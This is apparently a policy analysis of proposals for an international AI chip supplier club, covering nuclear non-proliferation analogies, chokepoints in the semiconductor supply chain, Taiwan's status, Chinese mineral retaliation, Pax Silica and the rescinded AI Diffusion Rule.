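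In December 2025 the United States allowed exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, explains this as a "moving gap" policy, in which Washington can release older technology as the frontier advances and still keep China permanently behind. The gap has narrowed, however. At the start of the Biden administration the goal was a lead of four to five years, and Elcano now puts the lead at six to 18 months.

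### How the aim changes the club

| | Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | O'Keefe's Chips for Peace | The Pause Button of Al Ramiah and colleagues | The toolmakers' club in Just Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Make developers safer | Make developers safer and spread the benefits | Stop all training above a ceiling | Keep China behind |
| Who joins | Chip-producing allies first, then countries that meet the standards | Democratic allies first, then most countries that accept the rules | Ideally every country | The United States and allies that make chipmaking tools |
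| What they control | State-of-the-art AI chips and the most advanced equipment for making them | Chips and equipment, perhaps cloud computing and model weights | Chips, key components and chip production | Chipmaking equipment |
| What a buyer must do | Regulate frontier AI and track its chips | Join, and regulate frontier AI | Pass identity checks, register chips and stay below the ceiling | China could not qualify |
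| Who checks | An International AI Agency | A central organisation, fellow members and national intelligence services | Auditors and inspectors | Each member's own government |
| What members gain | Continued access to new chips | Access to chips and models, and a share of the benefits | Assurance that nobody trains above the ceiling | A longer lead over China |

The two aims require different members. A club against China needs the countries that make advanced chips and tools, and they must be roughly equally worried about China. A Carnegie Endowment article, written after Donald Trump's election in 2024 and based on dozens of interviews, describes Americans who favour a "strategy of control". They would keep the most advanced AI technology within a small circle of close allies and shut out India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates as well as China. A safety club needs every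 country that has a frontier developer, so China's absence would leave a large gap in its coverage. The earlier clubs differed in the same way, as CoCom was aimed at the Soviet Union while the Nuclear Suppliers Group included it.

The control lists would differ too. A club that wanted to keep a rival behind would focus on chipmaking equipment, because a rival with the right machines can build its own chip industry. Its list would probably have to include older DUV machines and spare parts. A safety club could leave most of those uncontrolled and concentrate on large clusters of the newest chips, but it would also have to monitor the clusters in its members' own data centres. Either club might approve the sale of an H200 to a Chinese company, the first because the chip was no longer the best available and the second because the company had accepted safety rules and inspection.

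The aims can also conflict. A country that expects to be refused access whatever it does has no reason to accept safety conditions. Belfield presents his agreement as the milder policy because it would let China regain access to the newest chips if inspectors could verify its assurances. The Carnegie article describes supporters of a "strategy of leverage" who want to trade access to American AI technology for concessions, possibly including ones unrelated to AI, such as UN votes, military bases or a better trade balance. Suppliers that used their leverage for those would have less left for safety.

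### Chips and nuclear material

Belfield compares training a frontier model to enriching uranium, because each depends on a hard-to-produce input that governments could therefore regulate. Chips suit a supplier club better than nuclear dual-use items in one respect, because fewer companies make them. He reports 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list, but only one company for many of the steps in making AI chips. Chips suit a club less well in other respects.

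Nuclear suppliers can watch for particular materials and processes needed to make a bomb. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) notes that a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel. The United States has arrangements with nearly 50 countries that receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich. The line is a little less sharp than the article suggests, since a few countries extract plutonium to make civilian fuel. No such step separates a dangerous AI model from a harmless one, and the same chips can train either. A club would have to go by how many chips a buyer has gathered or how much compute one training run uses. A licensing officer cannot see either from a single order, which is why nearly all the safety proposals include a registry.

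AI chips also have far more legitimate buyers than nuclear technology does. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), note that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, while AI has uses in most parts of the economy. O'Keefe concedes this. Belfield responds by leaving ordinary buyers alone and focusing on the five to ten companies that can afford a frontier training run.

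That answer is available only while the club controls chips in bulk. If its control list includes models, the controls also affect the people who use them. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes how the US government sent the AI company Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including those working legally in the United States, could receive its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

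Nuclear technology changes slowly. Engineers can still enrich uranium with a centrifuge design from the 1970s, and as Horowitz and Kahn observe, even the oldest and crudest bomb transforms its owner's position. AI chips go out of date within a few years or even months, which Belfield sees as an advantage for suppliers because a buyer cannot stockpile enough of them to stay competitive. But this rapid change also makes a control list harder to maintain. Ansari reports that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months, while the EU's threshold for extra scrutiny has stayed at 10²⁵ FLOP.

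Reactor fuel is also used up, while chips are not. A reactor's owner has to keep buying fuel, so the supplier can make each delivery depend on good behaviour. A chip that has trained one model can train another the next month, or its owner can sell it, so a supplier that regrets a sale cannot wait for the chip to run out. In this respect chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, and a club that treated them like centrifuges would track each one until it was destroyed, as Belfield's registry is meant to do. The comparison fails for what the machines produce, because anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make another, while two countries cannot both use the same kilogram of enriched uranium.

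### The case against a non-proliferation approach

The best-known criticism came from Toner. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* responds to a 2025 paper in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed to keep malicious actors, such as terrorists, from getting AI that could help them cause a catastrophe. Governments would track advanced chips, companies would secure their model weights, and developers would build safeguards into the models. The three treated this as a separate issue from competition with other great powers. Toner largely accepts their account of the danger, including the risk of AI-assisted bioweapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, but she thinks seriously attempting their solution would be ineffective and would damage people's freedom.

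Her reason is that once a model reaches a given level of performance, the cost of matching it drops quickly, even though the cost of training the best model keeps rising. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by guarding enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Similarly, if governments tried to keep a fixed AI capability out of everyone's hands, their rules would become more invasive and less effective every year.

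Toner would use the "adaptation buffer", the time before a dangerous capability becomes cheap, to prepare. Governments might stockpile protective equipment, screen orders for synthetic DNA and help infrastructure operators improve their defences. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already made a similar argument in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), observing that restricting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers reach the frontier, and that it blocks useful applications along with harmful ones.

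Horowitz and Kahn object to the nuclear model as a whole. They call the nuclear regime an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others cannot get without them, and they do not think chips meet that condition. They point to reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually. They also think that freely available models may become good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, which would give governments much less reason to accumulate controlled chips. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, enforcing nuclear non-proliferation has also taken decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military conflict.

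Supporters of a safety club can accept much of Toner's argument because she limits its scope. She considers chip controls useless for preventing someone from running eight processors in a basement, but far more realistic for reducing the number of actors who can build the clusters, perhaps of hundreds of thousands of chips, that frontier training requires. She also excludes the risk that people lose control of AI systems, one of the main dangers that O'Keefe and the Pause Button aim to prevent. Belfield, O'Keefe and the Pause Button all focus on the largest training runs, so her objection applies much more directly to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang than to them.

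*How to Catch a GPU* addresses controls that go below the frontier. It acknowledges that buyers who need fewer chips can more easily get them outside an agreement, but denies that the approach breaks down at any particular cluster size. Governments could compensate by tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips. That might work for new AI chips from a handful of factories, but it does not help with the ordinary gaming chips that Toner has in mind. People already own these in large numbers, and Belfield's "very small yard" of controlled chips would leave them out.

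Belfield's dispute with Horowitz and Kahn is more about facts. In 2024 Belfield judged that smuggling was relatively small and that Chinese self-sufficiency was years if not decades away. A year later Horowitz and Kahn were more pessimistic on both counts, but they also grant that export controls give the controlling country time before competitors catch up. A club that provided only that time could still be worth having, and it is about the most that CoCom achieved. Toner also favours limited measures that postpone the spread of a capability, but she rejects plans to prevent it indefinitely. She has found that many people who speak of non-proliferation mean a delay of only a year or two when she presses them.

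Even if every supplier cooperated, Belfield's plan would depend on his assumption that developers will keep improving AI mainly by adding compute. He writes that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if developers learned to train frontier models with far less compute or to spread the training over many small sites.

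## Which states would have to join, and how much leverage would they have?

Proposals for an AI supplier club assume that a few states could cut an outsider off from advanced chips. One way to check this is to trace a chip such as Nvidia's Blackwell through production to see which firms can do the work at each stage and which governments license their exports.

### From design to finished chip

Epoch AI, which tracks AI hardware, finds that Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI compute. Nvidia is an American company that designs its chips and pays others to make them. Its main competitors, including AMD, Broadcom and Google, are also American. The strongest designer outside the United States is Huawei, in China.

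Chip designers need specialised software to lay out billions of transistors. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, forecast that Cadence would take 32% of this market in 2025, Synopsys 30% and Siemens 13%. Cadence and Synopsys are American. Siemens is German, but it entered the business by buying an American company, Mentor Graphics, and the US government has restricted sales by all three.

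A factory then prints the design onto a silicon wafer with lithography machines. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes EUV machines. Nikon, in Japan, is its only established competitor in the most advanced type of DUV machine. ASML relies on mirrors from Zeiss, in Germany, and on light sources that its subsidiary builds in California, so Germany and the US have some leverage over it. According to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026), the US commerce secretary told ASML in June that he feared one of its best machines had ended up in China. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine there.

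Printing is one of hundreds of steps in making a chip. Other machines deposit thin layers of material, etch them and inspect the result. Three American firms (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) and Japan's Tokyo Electron dominate the market for these machines, and together with ASML they receive well over half of world spending on chipmaking equipment. Japan is strongest in materials. Shin-Etsu and SUMCO make about half of the world's silicon wafers, and a few Japanese companies make nearly all the photoresist (a light-sensitive coating) that EUV printing requires.

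Fabrication is the most concentrated of the large stages. In the second quarter of 2026, Taiwan's TSMC had 72.5% of the revenue of foundries (factories that make chips to other firms' designs), South Korea's Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC had 5.4%, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *global semiconductor foundry market share* shows TSMC's share rising from 68% in early 2025 to 73% a year later, and Lahiri's *What Is Going On With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?* reports a Counterpoint figure of 75% for the third quarter of 2026. Zeng's *Foundry 2.0* (2026) forecasts a share of only 44% for TSMC in 2026, because it uses a broader definition of the industry that includes companies that make their own chips.

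None of these figures is specific to AI chips, where TSMC's share is higher because it makes nearly all of Nvidia's. TSMC does have competitors in the newest manufacturing process, known as 2-nanometre. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre chips to market in early 2026, before TSMC did. But those chips were for laptops and phones, and neither firm has shown that it could replace TSMC's output of large AI processors.

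The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives SK hynix 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and America's Micron 18% (the shares total 101% because of rounding). China's CXMT is not among the three, but The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) reports that CXMT already had 9% of the market for DRAM, the memory that makes up these stacks.

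Finally, a packaging plant joins the processor and the memory on a shared base. TSMC also leads in packaging, with a process called CoWoS. Zeng reports that the company has raised its target to 125,000 wafers a month. ASE in Taiwan, Amkor and Intel in the United States, and Samsung can do similar work.

| Stage | Main suppliers | States that would all have to refuse | When an outsider would run short (rough) |
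|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google | United States | At once, unless it has its own designs |
| Design software | Cadence, Synopsys, Siemens | United States, perhaps Germany | When it moves to a newer process |
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | When it builds a new factory |
| Advanced DUV lithography | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands, Japan | When it expands, or its machines need parts |
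| Other equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan | When it expands, or its machines need parts |
| EUV photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu | Japan | Within months, once stocks run out |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | Within months |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Within months |
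| Packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | Within months |

Belfield compares AI chips with nuclear dual-use items by counting manufacturers, and many steps in making the chips have only one to three. For a club, the relevant number is how many governments license those firms, and it is also small. No row of the table lists more than three states, whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 members.

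### The smallest club that could work

An outsider can get advanced chips by buying them or by building them, and a club has to close both routes.

A club can stop an outsider from buying finished AI chips only if every state whose firms can make them in quantity blocks the sale. At present those states are Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. If South Korea stayed out, an outsider with its own design could ask Samsung to fabricate the processor, supply the memory and package the two together. The outsider could still get chips this way, though they would probably be worse than Nvidia's and slow to arrive.

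The club can stop an outsider from making chips by withholding a single input that the outsider cannot get elsewhere. The Netherlands can do this alone for the newest chips, because no one else sells EUV lithography machines. But a factory can make chips within a few generations of the frontier using DUV machines, which Nikon also sells, so Japan would have to withhold them too.

A club therefore needs at least four members (the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands) to withhold only the newest chips, and it also needs Japan to block the DUV route. This assumes that the outsider is China or cannot buy from China. Chinese firms make AI chips too, so denying chips to a third country would depend on the Chinese ones remaining scarce or inferior.

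In principle, any state with a monopoly early in the supply chain could by itself stop an outsider from both making chips and buying them. A Dutch refusal to sell machines to an outsider does not prevent TSMC from selling it finished chips, so the Netherlands would also have to threaten to cut off TSMC's machines and spare parts if TSMC supplied that buyer. Japan could make the same threat with photoresist. In practice, the threat would hurt the state that made it, because ASML has only a handful of customers for EUV machines and TSMC is the largest.

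The United States is in a better position to act alone. Its firms design the chips, its equipment is in every advanced factory and its cloud companies buy much of the output, so TSMC could not easily replace it as a supplier or customer. The foreign direct product rule already uses this leverage, and the MATCH Act would extend it to allied toolmakers. But each use of this leverage loses Washington goodwill among the governments whose cooperation it would need in a club. The Dutch foreign trade minister lobbied against the bill on a visit to Washington in June 2026, according to IO+.

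Taiwan's refusal to supply chips would take effect fastest, since no other manufacturer has enough spare capacity to replace TSMC within a year or two, but Taiwan would also be the hardest member for a club to admit.

### Taiwan

Most states do not recognise Taiwan as a country. The People's Republic of China, which claims the island, took over China's seat at the United Nations in 1971 and opposes Taiwan's entry into bodies made up of states. Taiwan belongs to none of the four supplier clubs. Under the consensus rule, a single member that feared Beijing's reaction could keep Taiwan out of a new club, and so could China if it were a member.

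Pax Silica, the US-led group on AI supply chains, shows how governments work around this. Taiwan's position was less clear at first. When the group launched in December 2025, the State Department left Taiwan off its list of participants, but a fact sheet credited it as a guest contributor. *US Says Pax Silica May Add New Partners in Early 2026* (Chen, Wu and Gorin) lists the EU, Canada and the OECD as the other guests. Asked about Taiwan, Jacob Helberg, the official in charge, told reporters that it had been present at all the sessions where one would expect it to play an important role, according to Focus Taiwan, the English service of Taiwan's national news agency. Focus Taiwan also reported that Taiwan and the United States signed a joint statement endorsing the group's principles in January 2026. At the group's June 2026 summit, Taiwan was a "non-signatory participant" and sent its deputy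 minister of digital affairs (Focus Taiwan, 2026).

Taiwan could declare that it follows a supplier club's rules without joining, as Israel does with the nuclear Guidelines, and apply the same control list under its own law. But countries outside the club are not automatically told when a member denies an export, so Taiwanese officials might approve a buyer whom a member had just refused. They would also have no vote on a list that affected their economy more than any other. The World Trade Organization offers a better model. It admitted Taiwan in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", a status that leaves the question of statehood open. The same status would suit a supplier club, because export licensing is a customs matter, if the members were willing to tolerate Beijing's objections.

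Taiwan also has its own reasons for controlling exports. In September 2025 it announced restrictions on chip sales to South Africa, which had been trying to move Taiwan's representative office out of the capital. It suspended the restrictions two days later, when South Africa asked for talks. Since Taiwan has used chips to defend its standing abroad, it may want recognition in return for joining a club.

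Taiwan's importance may decline. TSMC's plant in Arizona already makes Blackwell chips, and Lahiri puts the company's planned investment in the United States at $265 billion. Chips that leave an American factory need an American licence, whatever Taiwan's status. Moving production to the United States would simplify membership but weaken Taiwan's bargaining position. For at least several years, though, most of TSMC's advanced production will remain on the island.

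### What determines leverage

Suppliers can control the whole market and still have little leverage. A buyer will accept their conditions only if it would lose more by being refused supply than by complying. This depends on the suppliers' joint market share and on the cost and delay of substitutes. The suppliers, in turn, will carry out a threat to refuse only if refusing is worth more to them than the lost sales and any retaliation combined, which depends largely on what the buyer can withhold from them.

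If the products are interchangeable, a club's control fails whenever suppliers outside the club can make more than the targeted buyer wants, however large the club's share is. Suppose a buyer wants 10% of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and South Korea refuses to sell but the United States does not. South Korean firms have over 80% of the market, but the American firm Micron could fill the whole order with its 18%. Micron's former customers could then buy the memory that the South Korean firms had withheld.

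Chip designers have to test each supplier's memory with each chip, so this reshuffling would take time, though it might not take very long. *Samsung strengthens its position in the HBM market in Q2 2026* (Shaik, 2026) reports that Samsung gained twelve percentage points of the market, and according to EconoTimes figures it did so in a single quarter.

Suppliers have less leverage over a buyer who can wait while it finds substitutes. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened its licensing of three chip materials for South Korea, whose factories bought most of them from Japanese firms. South Korean manufacturers used up stocks, found other sources (including a plant in Belgium) and invested in domestic production, and they kept their factories running. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. This was a mild test of leverage because Japan kept approving many shipments,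 but it left South Korea less dependent on Japanese suppliers.

AI chips are harder to replace than those materials, and the loss from going without new ones grows over time. Belfield cites projections that by 2030 one frontier training run could use tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, its leading chip of 2023. A state outside the club could still use AI on its existing chips, but it would fall further behind each year in training it.

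Refusing a sale also costs some suppliers more than others. TrendForce reports that TSMC's advanced production lines were fully booked in mid-2026, so TSMC could turn a customer away and sell the same capacity to another. ASML would find it harder to replace lost sales, because China is one of its main markets and Chinese firms buy DUV machines that other customers may not want. The Netherlands therefore gives up more than Taiwan for each sale it refuses, which may partly explain their difference in enthusiasm.

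Most countries, such as Kenya and Peru, could not seriously harm TSMC or Nvidia if the club refused to supply them. The Gulf states could withhold investment and cheap electricity for data centres, and India could close its large market. China, the country that proponents of a club worry about most, could do far more.

### China's minerals

China refines around nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and makes most of the powerful magnets that use them. Those magnets go into cars, missiles and the motors of chipmaking machines. China also produces almost all newly refined gallium and a large part of the world's germanium. Manufacturers need these two metals for radar, fibre-optic cable, infrared lenses and some specialised chips. Since 2023 China has restricted exports of these materials in response to controls on chips and other trade measures.

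| Date | China's measure | What happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Export licences for gallium and germanium | The Netherlands and Japan restricted chipmaking equipment |
| December 2024 | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | The United States restricted high-bandwidth memory, one day earlier |
| April 2025 | Export licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | The United States announced new tariffs, two days earlier |
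| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths, and for some foreign goods containing Chinese ones | The United States extended its controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted firms, ten days earlier |

China's licensing requirements of April 2025 had the quickest effect. Shipments of magnets fell sharply while Chinese officials worked through applications, and within weeks some carmakers in the United States, Europe and Japan had to halt production. In late May the United States increased the pressure on China by restricting sales of chip design software. It dropped that restriction six weeks later, in early July, as part of an agreement under which China would speed up its licences. The United States had almost complete control over the supply of this software, but it stopped using that control because its own factories needed Chinese magnets.

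China's October measures resembled the American foreign direct product rule. A foreign company would have needed China's permission to export certain goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Beijing planned to examine requests connected with advanced chips case by case, so chip suppliers were among the targets. Three weeks later, on 30 October, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea and agreed to a truce. China suspended the October measures until 10 November 2026 and its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026. The United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries for a year. The truce left China's licensing requirements from 2023 and April 2025 in place, so Chinese officials could still slow deliveries without announcing anything new.

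It is hard to know how much the minerals alone achieved, since the two governments were also bargaining over tariffs, farm goods and the chemicals used to make fentanyl. Still, they clearly raised R in the condition above, and a club would have to expect the same. Retaliation could also fall more heavily on some members than others. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant, which packages simple chips for cars. European carmakers warned of shutdowns, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. Beijing could put similar pressure on the club member that seemed least committed, and because the smallest club would need every member, it might have to persuade only one.

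Mineral leverage also weakens over time. Rare earth ores exist in many countries, and refiners can extract gallium as a by-product of making aluminium. Other countries stopped extracting it mainly because Chinese producers were cheaper. New refineries and magnet plants take years to build and may need subsidies, but they are much simpler than an EUV machine. If the club's members build them, China's power to retaliate will shrink, possibly before China can do without foreign chip tools.

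### Is Pax Silica a supplier club?

Pax Silica is largely meant to reduce that dependence. Accounts of its founding members differ. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, seven states signed its Declaration on 12 December 2025: Japan, the United States, Australia, Israel, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* adds the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, which attended the launch. The Netherlands did not sign until June 2026, in the same week as Germany and the EU. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) also lists India, Qatar, the Philippines, Finland, Sweden, Norway, Greece, Argentina, Costa Rica and Kazakhstan as members. By August there were 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank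 ITIF.

The Declaration, which NE Global reprints in full, commits its signers to very little. They "encourage" joint projects on everything from minerals to AI models, and "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They "understand the importance" of coordinating how they enforce their own policies to keep sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern", which they do not name. They intend to take complementary action against unfair trade practices "as appropriate". IO+ describes the Declaration as non-binding and notes that signing it committed the Netherlands to no mandatory payments or legal restrictions.

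Pax Silica is not legally binding, but neither are the existing supplier clubs. Unlike them, it lacks a control list, denial notifications and a no-undercut rule, and its members have not agreed to refuse anything to anyone. It also carries no licensing requirements, according to a Carnegie Endowment page (2026) that calls it an about-face from the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to limit chip exports to most of the world, which the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025. Helberg told the June meeting that "governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction". Members do not have to supply chips, and Kazakhstan, for example, is more useful for its minerals.

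The group moved a little closer to a supplier club on 15 November 2026, when ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text, in which the signers say that they share an understanding of which "sensitive technologies" they must protect, including goods, software, materials and knowledge. Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, reports that the definition covers technologies whose theft or illicit transfer would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the signers. This shared definition is a step towards a control list, but it contains no technical thresholds that a licensing officer could apply. The signers also agreed to set up working groups. One of the five proposed groups deals with AI security and resilience, and none deals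 with export licences.

China's foreign ministry answered the next day that AI is "a shared asset of humanity" and objected to "exclusive groupings". But the United States restricted China on its own. On the day of the signing, its Commerce Department issued a rule to stop companies headquartered in China from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries.

Pax Silica is better understood as a partnership for investment and supply security than as a supplier club. It could support one by making its members less vulnerable to Chinese retaliation, and its meetings give officials from most of the necessary states a place to negotiate it. Four of the five states in the smallest club have signed the original Declaration, and Taiwan has endorsed its principles. Only three of the five, the United States, Japan and South Korea, signed the San Francisco text. If its signers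 drew up a control list by themselves, they would leave out the Netherlands, which has the only maker of EUV machines, and Taiwan, where factories produce most AI chips.

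## Can access to chips be made conditional on safety commitments?

Nuclear suppliers have attached conditions of this kind to their sales for more than thirty years. In April 1992 the 27 governments that then followed the Nuclear Suppliers Group's Guidelines met in Warsaw and agreed on a condition for selling reactors, fuel and other items on the trigger list. As set out in the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992), suppliers should refuse such sales to any state other than the five the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, unless the buyer has an agreement in force that puts all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, present and future, under IAEA safeguards. Safeguards are the agency's bookkeeping and inspections to detect whether anyone has taken material for weapons.

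### The nuclear bargain

Under the older practice, inspectors covered only what the supplier had sold, so a state could import a reactor, open it to inspectors and run a plant next door that was closed to them. Under the 1992 condition, a buyer had to open all of its declared plants to inspectors to import even one reactor. According to a Zangger Committee paper published by the United Nations (2005), the Committee was still applying the narrower rule to buyers outside the NPT that year, although its members were discussing the wider one.

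A buyer first negotiates an agreement with the IAEA and declares its nuclear material. Inspectors then measure the material and compare it with the buyer's records, year after year. The supplier's licensing office only has to confirm that the agreement is in force. If the buyer later shuts the inspectors out, suppliers can stop delivering fuel and parts.

Requiring full inspection as a condition of supply would have achieved little if buyers could go to a supplier that did not require it. According to Nonpro Archive's *Page 4 from FCO 177-96* (2023), a summary of British Foreign Office notes from around 1991, Britain, France, Belgium and Switzerland had adopted this condition, and officials saw a need for a common policy among all suppliers. In its *1992 Public statement Warsaw* (1992), the Nuclear Suppliers Group recognised that commercial competition could compromise its members' shared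 aims and appealed to other exporters to adopt the same policy.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's condition that buyers accept full inspection changed little for most of them, because the NPT already required it. The condition mainly affected India, Pakistan and Israel, which had stayed outside the treaty. The Carnegie Endowment notes that it effectively cut off nuclear cooperation with all three, yet none of them opened all its plants to inspection in response.

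India got its exemption in 2008 anyway. Pacific Forum (2019) reports that during the talks India's foreign minister reaffirmed the country's moratorium on nuclear tests and its commitments not to pass enrichment technology to states that lacked it and to negotiate a further inspection agreement with the IAEA. Other members had proposed more than 50 amendments to the American draft. The Carnegie Endowment reported that, after more pressure from Washington, the final decision contained only a dozen superficial changes and none of the conditions Congress had written into American law. The group waived a condition it had kept for 16 years once the most powerful supplier wanted to trade with a large customer.

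The members had also allowed two exceptions from the start. Suppliers could still provide items essential to the safe running of an existing inspected plant, and they could honour existing contracts. *NSG Membership for India and Pakistan* (2019) explains that a state that joins later may also honour contracts it signed before joining. If an AI club made the same exception for earlier contracts, a supplier would have a reason to sign as many as it could before joining.

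The inspection condition applies only to the trigger list. For dual-use items such as the mass spectrometer, suppliers rely on the buyer's written assurances, which are a much weaker check. AI chips are closer to the mass spectrometer, because most buyers want them for ordinary work. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is stricter about enrichment equipment. Since 2011 it has asked for an agreement between the two governments, with "effective safeguards in perpetuity", before any transfer. Both enrichment equipment and chips can outlast the contracts under which they were sold.

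### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States came closest to a general set of conditions for AI chips in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, divided the world into three groups. Buyers from eighteen close partners could buy unlimited chips after giving a one-time certification. The United States wrote the rule alone, but these partners included Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan, the four states it would need for the smallest workable club. For countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, officials would refuse licenses by default.

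All other countries had a cap. The Bureau measured it in total processing performance, a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on, so that one cap could cover chips of several generations. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* converts the cap into 49,901 of Nvidia's H100 chips per country for 2025 to 2027 combined. A country could have up to twice as many if its government gave Washington suitable assurances. Each company could also buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these did not count towards the country's cap.

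Data-centre operators approved by the Bureau could go well beyond the caps. CSIS puts the limit for an approved company from a capped country at about 100,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2025 and 320,000 by the end of 2027. American cloud companies could build in most of the world if they kept at least half their AI computing power in the United States and put no more than 7% in any one capped country.

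In return, operators took on security duties. They had to build server rooms without windows, and either have guards patrol around the clock or install alarms with a 15-minute response. They could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government or armed forces of an embargoed country. Every six months they had to report how many chips they held and where, and American officials could audit their records and sites. They had to store the weights of the most advanced models on machines that no other organisation used. If a connection was fast enough to copy the weights within six months, they had to restrict it to a narrow, well-defined interface. Applicants from capped countries also had to explain how they would prove that the chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers.

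An operator that broke these rules could lose its approval, chip allocation and export licences. The Bureau also planned to make most licences for these chips valid for one year instead of the usual four, so that it could reconsider buyers more often.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the AI Diffusion Rule's requirements took effect, the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the rule, claiming it would have stifled American innovation (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025), a note by the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes this as the start of a rescission, with a formal notice and a replacement to follow but no date given for either. The strictest security duties were not due until January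 2026, so operators never had to meet them, and nobody knows how well they would have protected the chips or the weights.

### What a cap on chips can limit

The compute used in a training run is the number of chips, multiplied by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the length of the run. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the speed of an H100. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so suppose also that the run achieves 35% of full speed and lasts 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds.

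100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is almost three times 10²⁶ FLOP, the level the Diffusion Rule set as the frontier, according to CSIS. If each buyer put all its chips into one cluster, the same arithmetic gives the following results for the rule's limits.

| Buyer under the Diffusion Rule | H100s | FLOP in 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company buying without a licence, one year's purchases | 1,699 | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | More than 5 years |
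| Capped country, whole allocation | 49,901 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 66 days |
| Approved company in one country, end of 2027 | 320,000 | 8.7 × 10²⁶ | 10 days |

A cap is useful because officials can count chips before they leave the factory, whereas they would need access to the data centre to learn what a training run does. A cap also makes it harder to get round a compute limit by placing many small orders. But it restricts only how fast a country can train, and a developer with half as many chips can reach the same total compute in twice the time. CSIS describes the rule's objective as keeping the middle group of countries at least a generation behind the frontier. The cap alone could not have achieved this at first, because a capped country that pooled its entire allocation could have reached 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten weeks. The Bureau added a separate ban on training the most advanced models in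 those countries.

The cap would have become stricter with time. The same allocation is worth about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, and CSIS expected the number to halve again by 2027 as chips became more powerful. Meanwhile, developers in uncapped countries would have kept adding chips.

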